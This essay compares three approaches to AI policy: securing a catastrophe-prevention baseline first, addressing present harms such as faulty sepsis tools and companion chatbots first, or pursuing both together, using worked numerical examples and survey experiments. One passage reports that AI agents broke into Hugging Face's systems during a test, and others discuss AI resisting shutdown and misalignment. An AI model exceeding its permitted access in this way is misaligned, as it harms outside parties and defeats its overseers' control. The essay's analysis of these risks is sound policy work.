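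Bostrom later proposed Maxipok, a rule of thumb that people who want to do good impartially should "maximize the probability of an 'OK outcome'" (quoted in Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk*). An OK outcome is any outcome without an existential catastrophe. Taken literally, the rule gives strict priority to avoiding such a catastrophe, so no improvement to an acceptable future could make up for even a slightly lower chance of having one.

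*Against Maxipok*, from the research group Forethought, gives a counterexample. Suppose a world government would reduce the risk of extinction from 1% to zero, but lock in authoritarian rule and make all future civilization 5% less valuable. Without the world government, a future worth 100 has an expected value of 99, because there is a 1% chance of losing everything. With it, the value is a certain 95. Someone who follows Maxipok strictly would still choose the world government.

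Defenders of Bostrom replied to *Against Maxipok* on the Effective Altruism Forum that Forethought had tested a stricter rule than he had proposed. They also argued that most predictable ways of locking in a bad future would make it less than a tenth as good, and so would themselves count as existential catastrophes. These replies may justify Maxipok as a rule of thumb, but following the strict version would still mean choosing the worse option in the case of the 5% loss, even by utilitarian standards.

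Governments can put the baseline first without accepting Maxipok. Few voters add up the well-being of everyone who might ever live, and they don't need to. Scher and colleagues write that even a 10% chance of human extinction should be enough to motivate a halt. With about eight billion people alive, a 10% chance means 800 million deaths on average, not counting future generations. A baseline also has a stopping point, which Maxipok lacks.

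### The argument in five premises

Without Bostrom's utilitarianism, the case for securing the baseline first rests on five premises:

1. A catastrophe cannot be undone.
2. The wider aims presuppose surviving it.
3. The time to act is short.
4. Governments can agree on and carry out only a few things at once.
5. People who disagree about the good life can agree on this minimum.

One argument for securing minimum safety first is that a catastrophe cannot be undone. This is true of extinction, and probably of losing control to AI systems that resist being switched off. But the legal definitions of catastrophe include much smaller events. A cyberattack that destroys $1 billion of property counts under SB 53, though the owners can rebuild. Irreversibility also can't explain why preventing fifty deaths should come before preventing one suicide, since no death can be undone. The argument therefore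 gives a strong reason to prevent extinction first and a weaker one to give the same priority to everything that SB 53 covers.

A defender could reply that smaller disasters show where larger ones may come from. If a terrorist uses a model to make a pathogen that kills sixty people, luck may be all that prevented a pandemic. This is a good reply for pathogens, which spread, but a weaker one for a cyberattack on one company.

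The measures that prevent a catastrophe may themselves be hard to reverse. A worldwide power to shut down AI would be useful to a dictator. Barnett and Scher accept that governments could abuse an off switch, but think careful design and shared enforcement among countries can reduce the danger.

**The broader goals can be pursued only if humanity survives.** If humanity goes extinct, nobody can treat compulsive use or retrain clerks. But governments would still have to do both after a pandemic that killed a million people, so this premise too applies mainly to the worst cases. It also doesn't show that survival should always come first. People don't spend the whole evening checking the smoke alarm, but they do stop cooking when they smell smoke. The priority of safety depends on how high the risk already is, so the argument needs a threshold above which safety comes first.

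The baseline might also serve some of the wider aims directly. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) wants governments to cap the computing that companies can use to train and run AI. He would prevent systems that combine great autonomy, generality and intelligence, and encourage "tool AI" that people can control. One danger he wants to avoid is the mass automation of office work, so a cap could protect jobs as well as lives. But the cap would do little for people who already face fewer job openings because of existing models, and Aguirre expects tool AI to be highly disruptive too.

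**The time to act is short.** In March 2025 Aguirre cited forecasters who gave a 50% chance that AI with general human-level abilities, by some definition, would arrive within two to five years. By July 2026 the forecasts on Metaculus, the site he drew on, were August 2028 for a weak version of such AI and October 2032 for a fuller one. The dates have slipped by a year or two, but Congress often takes longer than that to pass a difficult law. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* rejects the urgency, arguing that people can remain in control of AI without drastic policy interventions.

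One reason to act early is that a limit on computing becomes harder to enforce as researchers find ways to get the same results with less of it. This holds even if forecasts of when superintelligence will arrive are wrong. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced the computing needed for a given result by a factor of 7.2, or about two years of progress in one step. If a law capped training at 10^25 operations, another such discovery would let a developer stay under the cap and still train a model that would once have needed 7.2 × 10^25. The regulator could lower the cap, but researchers would still know the method. A treaty would therefore have to restrict some research as well as computing, which would make it harder to win support for the treaty.

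**Governments can do only a few things at once.** Sobel's bill, for example, is a private member's bill. Pinsent Masons explains that such bills rarely become law because Parliament has little time for them and the government usually withholds its support. Lawmakers often propose them to raise awareness, according to MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026). The US Congress has much less room for new bills than state legislatures do. In September 2026, ten House members from both parties urged their leaders to fast-track AI oversight bills, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*.

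Scarcity alone doesn't show which aim should go first, and people who call talk of catastrophe a distraction from present harms also rely on it. Scarcity can even be a reason to put the more urgent aim second if that aim takes much longer to achieve. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one committee has to write two laws. Each month without a superintelligence law causes 10 units of harm, and each month without a chatbot law causes 1 unit. The superintelligence law takes 24 months to write and the chatbot law takes one. Writing the chatbot law first leads to 251 units of harm in total, while writing the superintelligence law first leads to 265.

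If the committee starts with superintelligence, it finishes that law after 24 months and the chatbot law after 25, so the total harm is 240 + 25 = 265 units. If it starts with chatbots, it finishes that law after one month and the superintelligence law after 25, so the total is 1 + 250 = 251. Starting with chatbots is better, even though superintelligence is ten times as urgent. But if the committee can write the superintelligence law in six months, starting with superintelligence is better, because the total harm is 60 + 7 = 67 units instead of 1 + 70 = 71.

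The case for securing the baseline first is therefore much stronger for a short, narrow law than for a long one. ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* calls for a "surgical" bill. Balsa Research's *Reasonable AI Policy* recommends focusing on high-end AI chips and data centers, and warns that badly aimed rules could cripple the industry or protect established companies without preventing extinction. But a narrow law is quicker to write only if legislators can agree on what it should limit.

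**People who disagree about the good life can agree on this minimum.** A religious conservative and a socialist may never agree on how much time teenagers should spend with chatbots, but both want their children to survive. ControlAI's campaign gives this some support. More than 100 British parliamentarians from different parties have backed its statement, including Viscount Camrose, a former Conservative minister for AI, and the Labour MP Anneliese Dodds. Baroness Kidron, best known for her work on children's safety online, also backs it, so at least one prominent campaigner on a present harm doesn't see the two causes as competing.

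But a hundred supporters make up only about 7% of the two Houses, and they have endorsed binding regulation of the most powerful AI systems, which is much vaguer than a 20-year ban. More specific bills have a harder time winning agreement. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a permanent American ban on superintelligence, with a pause in advanced AI development until a new federal agency had set rules. Several employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill, but both sponsors were progressives and it was unlikely to pass, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

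The definitions help explain the difference. ControlAI describes superintelligence as more intelligent than all of humanity combined. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, defines it to include any system that matches human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. A senator might support a ban on what ControlAI describes and still want every hospital to have a system that matches human performance. A patient with an incurable disease might oppose even the narrower ban if she thought AI was her best chance of a treatment. She values survival as much as the campaigners do, but the delay would harm her more.

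An off switch needs less agreement than a ban, because people have to agree only that governments should be able to stop dangerous projects. The senator and the patient could both support that, but they would have the same argument again when someone proposed using the switch.

### Strict and weighted priority in numbers

What the baseline-first view requires depends on whether the priority is strict or weighted. Suppose, using invented figures, that a government sets its threshold at a 1% chance of catastrophe in a decade and estimates the current chance at 2.0%. It can afford only one of two programs this year. Option A, more inspectors for frontier models, cuts the chance to 1.5%. Option B, limits on companion chatbots and help for displaced workers, leaves it at 2.0% but brings a certain social gain, W.

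An official who follows strict priority chooses A however large W is, because the risk is still above the threshold. She would have to choose A even if it cut the risk by only one in a million.

An official who follows weighted priority compares the two gains. Let C be the cost of the catastrophe in the same units as W, including any extra weight he gives to catastrophes. Option A reduces the chance by half a percentage point, or 0.005, so it is worth 0.005 × C. He chooses A only if

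0.005 × C > W, or C > 200 × W.

If W is $50 billion, he would choose Option A only if the catastrophe would cost more than $10 trillion, which is equivalent to a million deaths at $10 million each. If the catastrophe would kill only fifty people, Option A would be worth $2.5 million, and he would choose B. Weighted priority can therefore put inspectors ahead of help for workers when the danger is a pandemic or worse, but hardly ever when it is an accident that barely meets SB 53's definition.

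Strict priority still applies after Option A, because a 1.5% chance of catastrophe is above the threshold. Suppose a second program lowers the chance to 0.9%, which is below the threshold. Even the strict official can now weigh further safety against other goods. A third program that cut the chance from 0.9% to 0.8% would be worth 0.001 × C, or $20 billion if the catastrophe would cost $20 trillion. Both officials would choose the $50 billion gain from Option B over this program. At the start, with the same C, Option A was worth $100 billion, so both would have chosen A.

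If the catastrophe would cost $5 trillion, Option A is worth $25 billion, so the strict official chooses A and the weighted official chooses B. But the government may only need to decide which program to start this year and which to start next year. If Option B brings $5 billion a year for ten years, postponing it by one year costs $5 billion, while abandoning it costs $50 billion. These figures assume that the harm doesn't grow during the delay and that later help works as well as early help.

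Postponing Option A may cost little too. If its benefit also accrues evenly over ten years, waiting a year loses $2.5 billion of the $25 billion, and the weighted official would still start with B. He would start with A if it had to begin this year or never, because waiting would then lose the whole $25 billion. In that case, C has to exceed only 20 times W, not 200 times. The low cost of postponing B therefore supports the baseline-first view only if postponing A costs more than postponing B, and the claim that time is short makes that plausible.

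Both rules depend on estimates, but in different ways. Suppose another expert puts the current chance of catastrophe at 0.9% instead of 2.0%. Under strict priority, the obligation to choose A disappears. Because the record of AI accidents is such limited evidence, almost any figure between the two would be defensible, so companies would have an incentive to argue for an estimate just below the threshold and campaigners for one just above it. Weighted priority depends instead on how much Option A reduces the risk. If A cuts the chance by a quarter of a percentage point instead of half, C has to exceed 400 times W instead of 200 times. This weakens the case for A and may change the decision, but it doesn't remove the case entirely.

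The choice of threshold matters just as much. At 3%, the government in the example would already be below it and could weigh A against B from the start. At 0.1%, strict priority might never end. Other industries don't offer an obvious figure to copy. The forum post *New AI safety treaty paper out* cites the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's goal of keeping the frequency of reactor core damage below 1 in 10,000 a year. That is about 0.1% in a decade, a tenth of the threshold in the example, but it applies to a single reactor. The country has more than 90 reactors, so the chance that at least one suffers core damage in a decade could approach 9% even if every reactor meets the goal. A threshold for AI would likewise have to specify whether it applies to each company or to all of them together. If five companies each kept their chance of causing a catastrophe at 1% and the risks were independent,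 the public would face a chance of almost 5%.

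## The case for putting present harms first

The chances of catastrophe in the last examples were invented because nobody has reliable figures. People who would start with present harms think governments shouldn't use such numbers to set priorities, especially when they could be helping people AI has already hurt.

Some of the people harmed by AI today are easy to identify. The hospital software company Epic offered a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In real hospitals, it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alerts. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor explain in *AI as Normal Technology*, their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, that this happened because one of the tool's inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis. In testing, the tool had therefore relied partly on the diagnosis it was supposed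 to make. A regulator can count the missed patients, make the company remove that input, and check whether the tool then misses fewer.

No AI has permanently escaped human control, so regulators have no victims to count, and experts disagree about how it would happen. If a government passes a law to prevent it and it never happens, nobody can tell whether the law worked or the danger was never real. With hospital software, an official can see whether her rules reduce missed diagnoses and correct her mistakes. She might therefore spend this year on that software even if she thinks extinction would be far worse than any number of missed diagnoses.

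Remedies for known harms are also more developed. *From Doomsday to Due Diligence* (Kasirzadeh, 2025) describes a review of 383 peer-reviewed papers on AI safety published up to November 2023. About two-thirds proposed or tested a specific way to reduce a risk, and very few dealt with extinction. Kasirzadeh wants lawmakers to require tests against deliberate attacks for any AI system used where safety or rights are at stake, and to set up a confidential database of near misses, as aviation has. Lawmakers could do both without agreeing on whether superintelligence is possible.

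However, most of these papers deal with engineering faults and cybersecurity, so they are much more useful to the hospital than to the student who talks to a chatbot until three in the morning or the clerk who lost their job. The existence of tested remedies is therefore a reason to fix faulty software first, but not necessarily a reason to prioritize compulsive use and job displacement.

### An early statement of the view

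In May 2023, leading AI scientists and executives signed a statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) replied in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* that other AI risks were as important and much more urgent.

Lazar and his co-authors argued that if the signers believed existing AI systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, the executives among them should shut down their data centers at once and hand everything over to governments. If the signers thought the danger was further off and depended on an unpredictable scientific advance, Lazar and his co-authors wanted governments to give more weight to harms they could already reduce. They also expected people to do serious damage with AI's help long before an AI could do it alone. They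 asked why anyone would trust governments to deal with future AI if those governments would not do the hard work of dealing with existing AI.

Putting present harms first leaves out a danger that is several years away. Preparing for that danger also takes several years, so Barnett and Scher want governments to build their off switch early.

Lazar and colleagues partly answer this by arguing that institutions built for present harms would also prepare governments for new ones. This is plausible for some institutions. Inspectors who learn to find the fault in a sepsis tool will be better at examining the next generation of models. Even a crude AI could kill millions by accident if it were connected to nuclear weapons, and Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* argues that flawed, less intelligent systems are more likely to cause such accidents than superintelligent ones. But officials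 who retrain clerks will learn little about pathogens, so how well a government prepares depends on which present harms it starts with.

### Resilience in place of drastic prevention

Narayanan later worked with Kapoor to develop his side of the argument. They use "normal technology" to mean something like electricity or the internet, which changes society profoundly but over decades, and which people can control. They think that if AI is normal in this sense, job losses in particular occupations, inequality and the concentration of power become far more important than the catastrophic risks.

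Some supporters of putting present harms first reject estimates of the chance of catastrophe, which often differ by orders of magnitude, because forecasters have neither a record of similar events nor a precise model to base them on. They argue that governments should choose policies that people with different values can accept, and that still help, or at least do no harm, if the assumptions behind them turn out to be wrong. Such policies would aim to reduce uncertainty, for example by funding research on how criminals use AI, and to build resilience, the ability to take a shock and keep working.

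Email fraud shows how resilience works. Training a model to refuse to write persuasive emails will either block honest users or fail to stop criminals, because the model cannot detect whether the user will send them to customers or to victims. Email filters, secure browsers and staff training protect people no matter who wrote the message. Narayanan and Kapoor would similarly stop bioterrorists by screening their purchases of materials, whether they learned the method from a chatbot or a library. These defenses help against both present crime and future catastrophe, so governments that build them don't have to decide which comes first.

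Narayanan and Kapoor oppose nonproliferation, meaning policies that limit who can obtain powerful AI, such as licenses to build it or bans on models that anyone can download. They argue that as training gets cheaper, governments could enforce such limits only with increasing surveillance. If a few companies supplied everyone, one flaw in a popular model would expose every product that used it.

These objections would not apply to much of a narrow bill. Narayanan and Kapoor favor transparency rules, incident reporting and whistleblower protection whatever AI turns out to be. They would object to licensing, and probably to a regulator with broad power to decide which models may exist. So they disagree with ControlAI about nearly everything, but they disagree much less with the sponsors of a bill on testing and reporting.

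Their advice is weakest on openly released models. They want governments to promote these models cautiously and be ready to change course, though they admit that promoting them could make a superintelligence harder to control. Suppose a government encourages a company to publish a model in 2027, and evaluators find in 2029 that people can easily adapt it to design pathogens. Changing the policy then would not take back the copies, so the government needs stronger evidence before encouraging a release than before adopting a policy it can reverse.

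### Rights, experts and safety-washing

In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a 2025 position paper from the nonprofit AlgorithmWatch, Müller and Spielkamp are more concerned with how governments set priorities. They take long-term risks seriously but object to the way many people argue about them. They say that people who treat superintelligence as inevitable ask only how to make it safe, not whether anyone should build it. This is a fair criticism of some companies, but not of ControlAI, which wants governments to forbid superintelligence.

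People who put present harms first also object to false precision. Expert estimates of the chance of an unprecedented event are personal judgments, not observed frequencies like the share of coin tosses that land heads. Yet multiplying even a 1% chance of extinction by all the people who might ever live produces a number that outweighs anything that happens only to people now, including violations of their rights. This is a strong objection to Bostrom's Maxipok, but a weaker one to a minimum safety baseline, which doesn't depend on counting future people.

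Müller and Spielkamp would put rights first, give affected people a say, and rely on local evidence. For example, when AlgorithmWatch studied chatbots during elections in Germany and Switzerland, it found that safeguards against misinformation did not work well for regional candidates. An evaluator on another continent testing the models for dangerous capabilities would probably miss this problem.

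But a commitment to rights does not by itself put present harms first. Someone who dies in an engineered pandemic loses every right she had, and a government that takes her right to life seriously might therefore give minimum safety strict priority. Müller and Spielkamp also suggest that rights violations may weaken democracies until they can no longer cooperate against existential threats. That would be a reason to count some present harms as causes of catastrophe, but it is also a forecast with several uncertain steps, and they accept that it needs more research.

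The definition of safety also matters, because it affects whom legislators listen to. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, argue that the field should include all research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI, but they say many researchers and organizations treat it as the study of catastrophes from future systems. A legislature that accepts this narrower definition will not think to invite a specialist in privacy or misinformation when it wants advice on AI safety, and funders will rank her work lower before reading it.

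People who would put present harms first think that neglecting these harms would be a loss even for those who care only about catastrophe. A language model can produce both hate speech and bomb instructions because of what was in its training text, so a researcher who learns to prevent one may learn something about preventing the other. She can also test her methods on existing models, whereas anyone working on future models has to assume that they will behave similarly to current ones.

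A narrow definition of safety also makes it easier for companies to safety-wash, or use talk about safety to look responsible while resisting effective regulation. Suppose a company publishes a long plan to keep its future models from helping terrorists, then uses its reputation for caution to fight limits on a companion chatbot that keeps teenagers awake. If legislators think of safety only as preventing catastrophe, they may not notice the contradiction. They can guard against this by judging each product on the harm it does and by calling a narrow bill a catastrophic risk bill instead of an AI safety bill.

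The rest of the argument for a broad definition is less convincing. Harding and Kirk-Giannini compare imaginary research communities and prefer one that ranks every project by how much harm it is expected to reduce. Such a community will do well almost by definition. A real one with the same broad definition might focus on harms that are easy to measure or attract publicity. Harding and Kirk-Giannini reply that work on catastrophe would keep its priority if that priority were justified, but they suspect it wouldn't be. People who put the baseline first suspect the opposite, and choosing a definition can't settle which of them is right.

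### Does talk of catastrophe distract from present harms?

Many critics make a stronger claim, that talk of catastrophe is itself a reason why governments neglect present harms. Writing in Scientific American in 2023, Alex Hanna and Emily Bender accused AI companies of using pseudoscientific reports to direct regulators' attention to imaginary scenarios. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, set out the reasoning as follows:

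1. Talk of existential risk from AI has four effects:
   - It increases hype and investment.
   - Technology executives dominate debates on AI policy while arguing that companies should regulate themselves.
   - AI companies frame public discussion around future risks.
   - Political leaders concentrate their bills on possible future AI.
2. If it has these effects, it distracts from dealing with the real harms that AI causes today.
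3. Therefore, it distracts from dealing with those harms.

The conclusion follows from the two premises, but Swoboda and his co-authors doubt both. One of them, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extinction risk, so the group is not neutral.

Investment in generative AI grew almost eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion. ChatGPT's success would have attracted both investors and people worried about extinction, so it is a simpler explanation for this growth than talk of extinction. Tobacco and energy executives have also dominated policy debates, and they did it by playing risks down. Executives can therefore dominate a debate without talking about extinction, though such talk might still help them.

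Swoboda and colleagues have less evidence on how companies frame the debate. They note that Google's chief executive called biased images from the company's Gemini model unacceptable, and that whistleblowers accused OpenAI of using restrictive agreements to keep employees from warning regulators about risks. Neither case shows what companies emphasize to legislators.

Their evidence on legislation is dated. They note that California's governor signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk. Since then, California, New York and Illinois have all passed frontier laws, so politicians now pay more attention to future AI. But states can still legislate on present harms, as Connecticut's law shows with its rules on companion chatbots and layoffs.

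The second premise assumes that attention to one AI risk takes attention away from another. But a senator who starts to worry about superintelligence might spend less time on farm subsidies, not on other AI risks, or might become interested in AI generally and take up chatbots too. Swoboda and his co-authors accept that some trade-offs are real. For example, a regulator worried about bias might have companies clean up their training data, which someone worried about superintelligence could consider a waste of effort.

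### What the experiments and the record show

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025) tested part of the claim on the public. Hoes and Gilardi ran three online experiments with 10,800 people between February and June 2024: 3,000 Americans in the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in the second, and 4,800 Americans in the third. They assigned participants to read five headlines with short lead texts about existential risks, about immediate risks such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, while a control group read none. They used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in style would not affect the answers.

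Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely the harms were within ten years, and how large their impact would be. If talk of extinction distracts people, those who read about it should rate immediate harms lower than the control group does. The table gives the average difference. An adjusted P value below 0.05 is usually taken to mean that chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference.

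| Rating | Study | Scale | Effect of existential-risk headlines | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
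| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Only the drop of 0.42 points in Study 2 suggests distraction, and it narrowly misses the usual standard for statistical significance after the adjustment for multiple tests. The adjustment is needed because Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. If none of those effects were real, three or four would still look significant at the 5% level by chance. The drop also did not reappear in Study 3, which was larger and had each person rate every statement instead of one per category. The other estimates for immediate harm are positive, so if the headlines had any effect, they may have made people slightly more worried about AI in general.

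In Study 3, participants in every group also thought AI was both more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones and more likely to cause them. These opinions give some democratic support to starting with present harms, but they don't measure how large either risk is.

These experiments measured what people thought just after reading a few headlines, so they cannot show the effects of years of coverage. Participants could also rate both kinds of harm highly, whereas a committee cannot hold hearings on pathogens and layoffs at the same time.

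Swoboda and colleagues also cite evidence closer to policy. In 2023, after warnings about extinction became prominent, President Biden issued an executive order that covered bias, fraud and job displacement. Google searches on AI ethics and related harms grew or held steady. Foundations kept paying for work on present harms. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave $1.33 million to the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, more than twice its 2021 grant. The British government's AI Safety Summit that November did concentrate on catastrophe, and three of its four roundtables on risk covered subjects related to extinction. Swoboda and colleagues reply that an international summit naturally deals with global dangers, just as climate summits spend less time on local air pollution.

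Warnings about extinction therefore probably did not cause interest in present harms to collapse. But present harms might have received even more money and attention without those warnings, and data on searches and grants don't show how officials spend their time. To test the distraction claim properly, researchers would need to compare committee hours, agency budgets and lobbying on each subject with what they would have been without the warnings. Until someone does, critics can reasonably suspect that the warnings distract Congress, but they have no good evidence that the warnings distract the public.

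### Small chances of very large harms

The 2023 *Nature* editorial "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today" argued that talk of doomsday encouraged a race between countries, weakened the case for regulating companies, and let a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the debate.

Price (2023) replied in *Big Bang, Low Bar* that the editors had overlooked a basic rule of risk management. The worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. Emergency rooms follow this rule when they test many people with chest pain who turn out to be healthy, because missing a heart attack is much worse than doing an unnecessary test. NASA broke it in 1986, when it launched the space shuttle *Challenger* after engineers warned that the cold could make its seals fail. The shuttle exploded, killing seven people. NASA's managers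 said they aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, while some of its engineers put the actual risk at about 1 in 100.

Price suggests commercial aviation as a very rough guide to the acceptable risk from an AI that could kill everyone. With about 100,000 flights a day and three serious accidents a year, roughly one flight in 10 million has a serious accident, and he would treat that rate as the upper limit. With eight billion people alive, a 1 in 10 million chance of killing them all still amounts to 800 deaths on average. But the risk this limit allows depends heavily on what corresponds to a flight, which Price does not specify. If it is the release of a frontier model and companies release 50 a year, the limit allows a chance of extinction of about 1 in 200,000 a year. If it is a single chatbot conversation and people have a billion of those a day, the limit allows about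 a hundred extinctions a day.

An obvious objection is that the rule would let anyone block anything by describing a terrible enough disaster. Philosophers call this Pascal's mugging, after a story in which an unarmed thief promises his victim an enormous reward for handing over his wallet. However unlikely the victim thinks the reward is, the thief can promise a larger one to compensate. Price answers that the rule needs expert judgment to filter out such claims, and that the claimed chances of an AI disaster are far from tiny. In one survey that Hoes and Gilardi cite, the median machine learning researcher gave a 5% probability to outcomes such as human extinction if AI reached human-level intelligence. Narayanan and Kapoor would reply that figures like this have no foundation, but that objection applies equally to assuming the probability is zero.

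Price is right that the editors should not have told people to stop talking about catastrophe, but he does not show that governments should deal with it first. An emergency room that takes chest pain seriously still sets broken arms, and Price recommends working on both kinds of AI risk together. Taking a danger seriously may also mean only studying it, which requires giving up much less than banning a technology.

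### Is catastrophic risk still speculative?

Critics often call catastrophic risk speculative without defining the word. Narayanan and Kapoor call a risk speculative if nobody knows whether it is really zero and further research could settle the matter. In early 2025, for example, astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. It was either going to hit or not, and more measurements resolved the question. Nuclear war is not speculative in this sense, because no measurement now can reveal whether it will happen.

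They consider catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI acts against its developer's or user's intent on a huge scale, by far the most speculative of the risks they discuss. One reason is that companies would notice smaller failures first. If someone sent a robot to get paperclips as quickly as possible and it stole them, its makers would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone trusted it with something important. They also expect most risks to come from using AI rather than developing it.

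The events of 2026 weaken parts of this case. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems while taking a test, so an outside company suffered the kind of failure that testing is supposed to catch safely. Models have also gained dangerous abilities, as OpenAI's rating of Astra and Anthropic's report on Mythos 5 show. Nobody can now reasonably put the chance of serious harm from these abilities at zero, so the objection that such risks are speculative is much weaker for cyberattacks and weapons.

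The case for putting present harms first is much stronger against predictions of extinction than against warnings about agents that break into companies. An agent that breaks into one company is very different from a system that nobody on Earth can switch off, and the break-in doesn't show how likely such a system is. Narayanan and Kapoor can add that the best protection against agents like those in July is one they already recommend, better security for the systems that criminals attack too.

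Forecasts of mass unemployment are also speculative. Someone who refuses to base policy on contested predictions has to limit help for workers to the jobs and openings that AI has already taken, and cannot use the predicted loss of most office work as a reason to act early. But she does have a reason to work on the security of AI agents now, because Hugging Face is an identifiable victim, like the patients whom the sepsis tool missed.

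## The case for pursuing the aims together

Supporters of pursuing the aims together think many policies help against both present and future dangers, as better computer security does. Some argue that present harms make a catastrophe more likely, others that one law can deal with several harms, and others that different agencies can pursue different aims at the same time. These arguments often appear together, but they support different policies, and a legislator can accept one and reject the others.

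### Present harms as causes of catastrophe

The philosopher Toby Ord calls something an existential risk factor if it makes an existential catastrophe more likely without being one itself. For example, a war between great powers might not directly threaten humanity's survival, but it could push governments to build and use worse weapons. In *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022) suggest that existing AI can also be a risk factor. They describe several ways it could contribute to such a catastrophe, most of which don't require human-level AI.

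One path begins with social media companies, which design recommendation systems to keep people on their sites. Posts that make people angry do this well. Voters become more polarized, the politicians they elect refuse to compromise, and legislatures struggle to pass laws against serious dangers. Misinformation can also make people less willing to accept vaccines, so a pandemic kills more of them. Another path begins with rivalry between states. A government that fears losing an AI race may neglect safety and take money from work on other dangers, and the rivalry could end in a nuclear or biological war. Governments also use AI to watch their citizens, which could help a dictatorship last indefinitely.

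The evidence is strongest for the first steps on these paths. Researchers have documented disinformation campaigns, false claims about COVID-19 vaccines and the spread of AI surveillance. The last steps are conjecture. Nobody has shown, for example, that a divided electorate will keep a legislature from preventing an existential catastrophe. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen tentatively conclude that rivalry between states matters most, since it affects five of the six sources of existential risk they consider, while surveillance affects only one. They call such comparisons speculative at best, and a strong effect on one source could matter more than weak effects on five.

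None of these paths includes job loss. Compulsive use is more closely related, because the systems that divide voters also keep people scrolling, but a student who uses a companion chatbot compulsively doesn't necessarily become more partisan. The paths therefore give a legislature more reason to regulate recommendation systems, or to seek agreements with rival states, than to limit companion chatbots. They can even support addressing catastrophic AI risks first, because an urgent social harm could distract governments from those risks. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen cite similar warnings that COVID-19 could distract governments from climate change and nuclear weapons.

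Even a real causal link may not change the order. In the earlier example, a government could afford either inspectors, who cut the chance of catastrophe from 2.0% to 1.5%, or chatbot limits and help for workers, which brought a social gain W. Suppose the social program also cuts the chance of catastrophe to 1.9%. An official who follows strict priority still chooses the inspectors, because they reduce the risk five times as much. If C is the cost of the catastrophe, an official who follows weighted priority chooses them only if

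(0.005 − 0.001) × C > W, or C > 250 × W.

Without the causal link, the cost of the catastrophe, C, had to exceed only 200 × W, or $10 trillion if W is $50 billion. With the link, it has to exceed $12.5 trillion. This makes the social program somewhat more attractive, but the strict official would switch to it only if it reduced the risk by more than the inspectors did.

### Gradual disempowerment

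*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could permanently lose control of their future without any AI rebelling, because companies and governments would no longer need their work.

The economy, culture and the state currently serve people fairly well, both because people steer them deliberately, for example by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and because they depend on people's work. About 60% of US economic output goes to pay for labor, and most consumers can spend money only because they or their relatives earn it. Governments need workers to tax, and they need soldiers and police officers, who may refuse an order to shoot. If AI did all this work, a government could ignore its citizens much more easily. Companies that profited from replacing workers could also use the money to lobby against laws that would stop them. In the worst case,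 people could no longer influence any important decision or even secure food and energy for themselves.

Suppose a government collects $100 billion a year, $70 billion of it from workers and $30 billion from other sources. If half the workers strike for a year, it loses at least $35 billion. Suppose AI then replaces most workers, and the government collects $10 billion from those who remain and $90 billion from AI companies. A strike by half the remaining workers would cost it $5 billion. Workers can still vote, but they have lost most of their economic leverage.

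On this view, job displacement belongs in the minimum safety baseline because people's work helps protect them from permanently losing control. The usual definition of catastrophe would not cover this danger, because "loss of control over AI systems" suggests systems that disobey. People could lose control even if every system did exactly what its owner wanted.

Part of the argument is well supported. Governments depend on their citizens' work and taxes, and this dependence has probably made some of them more responsive. Kulveit and colleagues point out that states extended schooling and political rights when they needed skilled workers and motivated soldiers. They compare a future AI-funded government to a rentier state, which lives on income such as oil revenue and can use it to buy the loyalty of the elite and the army.

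But political scientists disagree about how much oil itself harms democracy, and Norway has remained a democracy despite its oil. *Position* (2026), which uses the same comparison to argue for a tax on the tokens AI models process, overstates its case by including Saudi Arabia and Oman among states where most citizens live in abject poverty. Pensioners are another counterexample. They do little paid work, yet democracies spend heavily on them, partly because they vote.

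Kulveit and colleagues could reply that pensioners live in states that still need younger people's work. Norway was also a democracy before it found oil, so its example may show only that strong institutions can survive oil wealth if they are already in place. That would be a reason to act early, as *Position* recommends, before governments lose their incentive to tax AI for the public's benefit.

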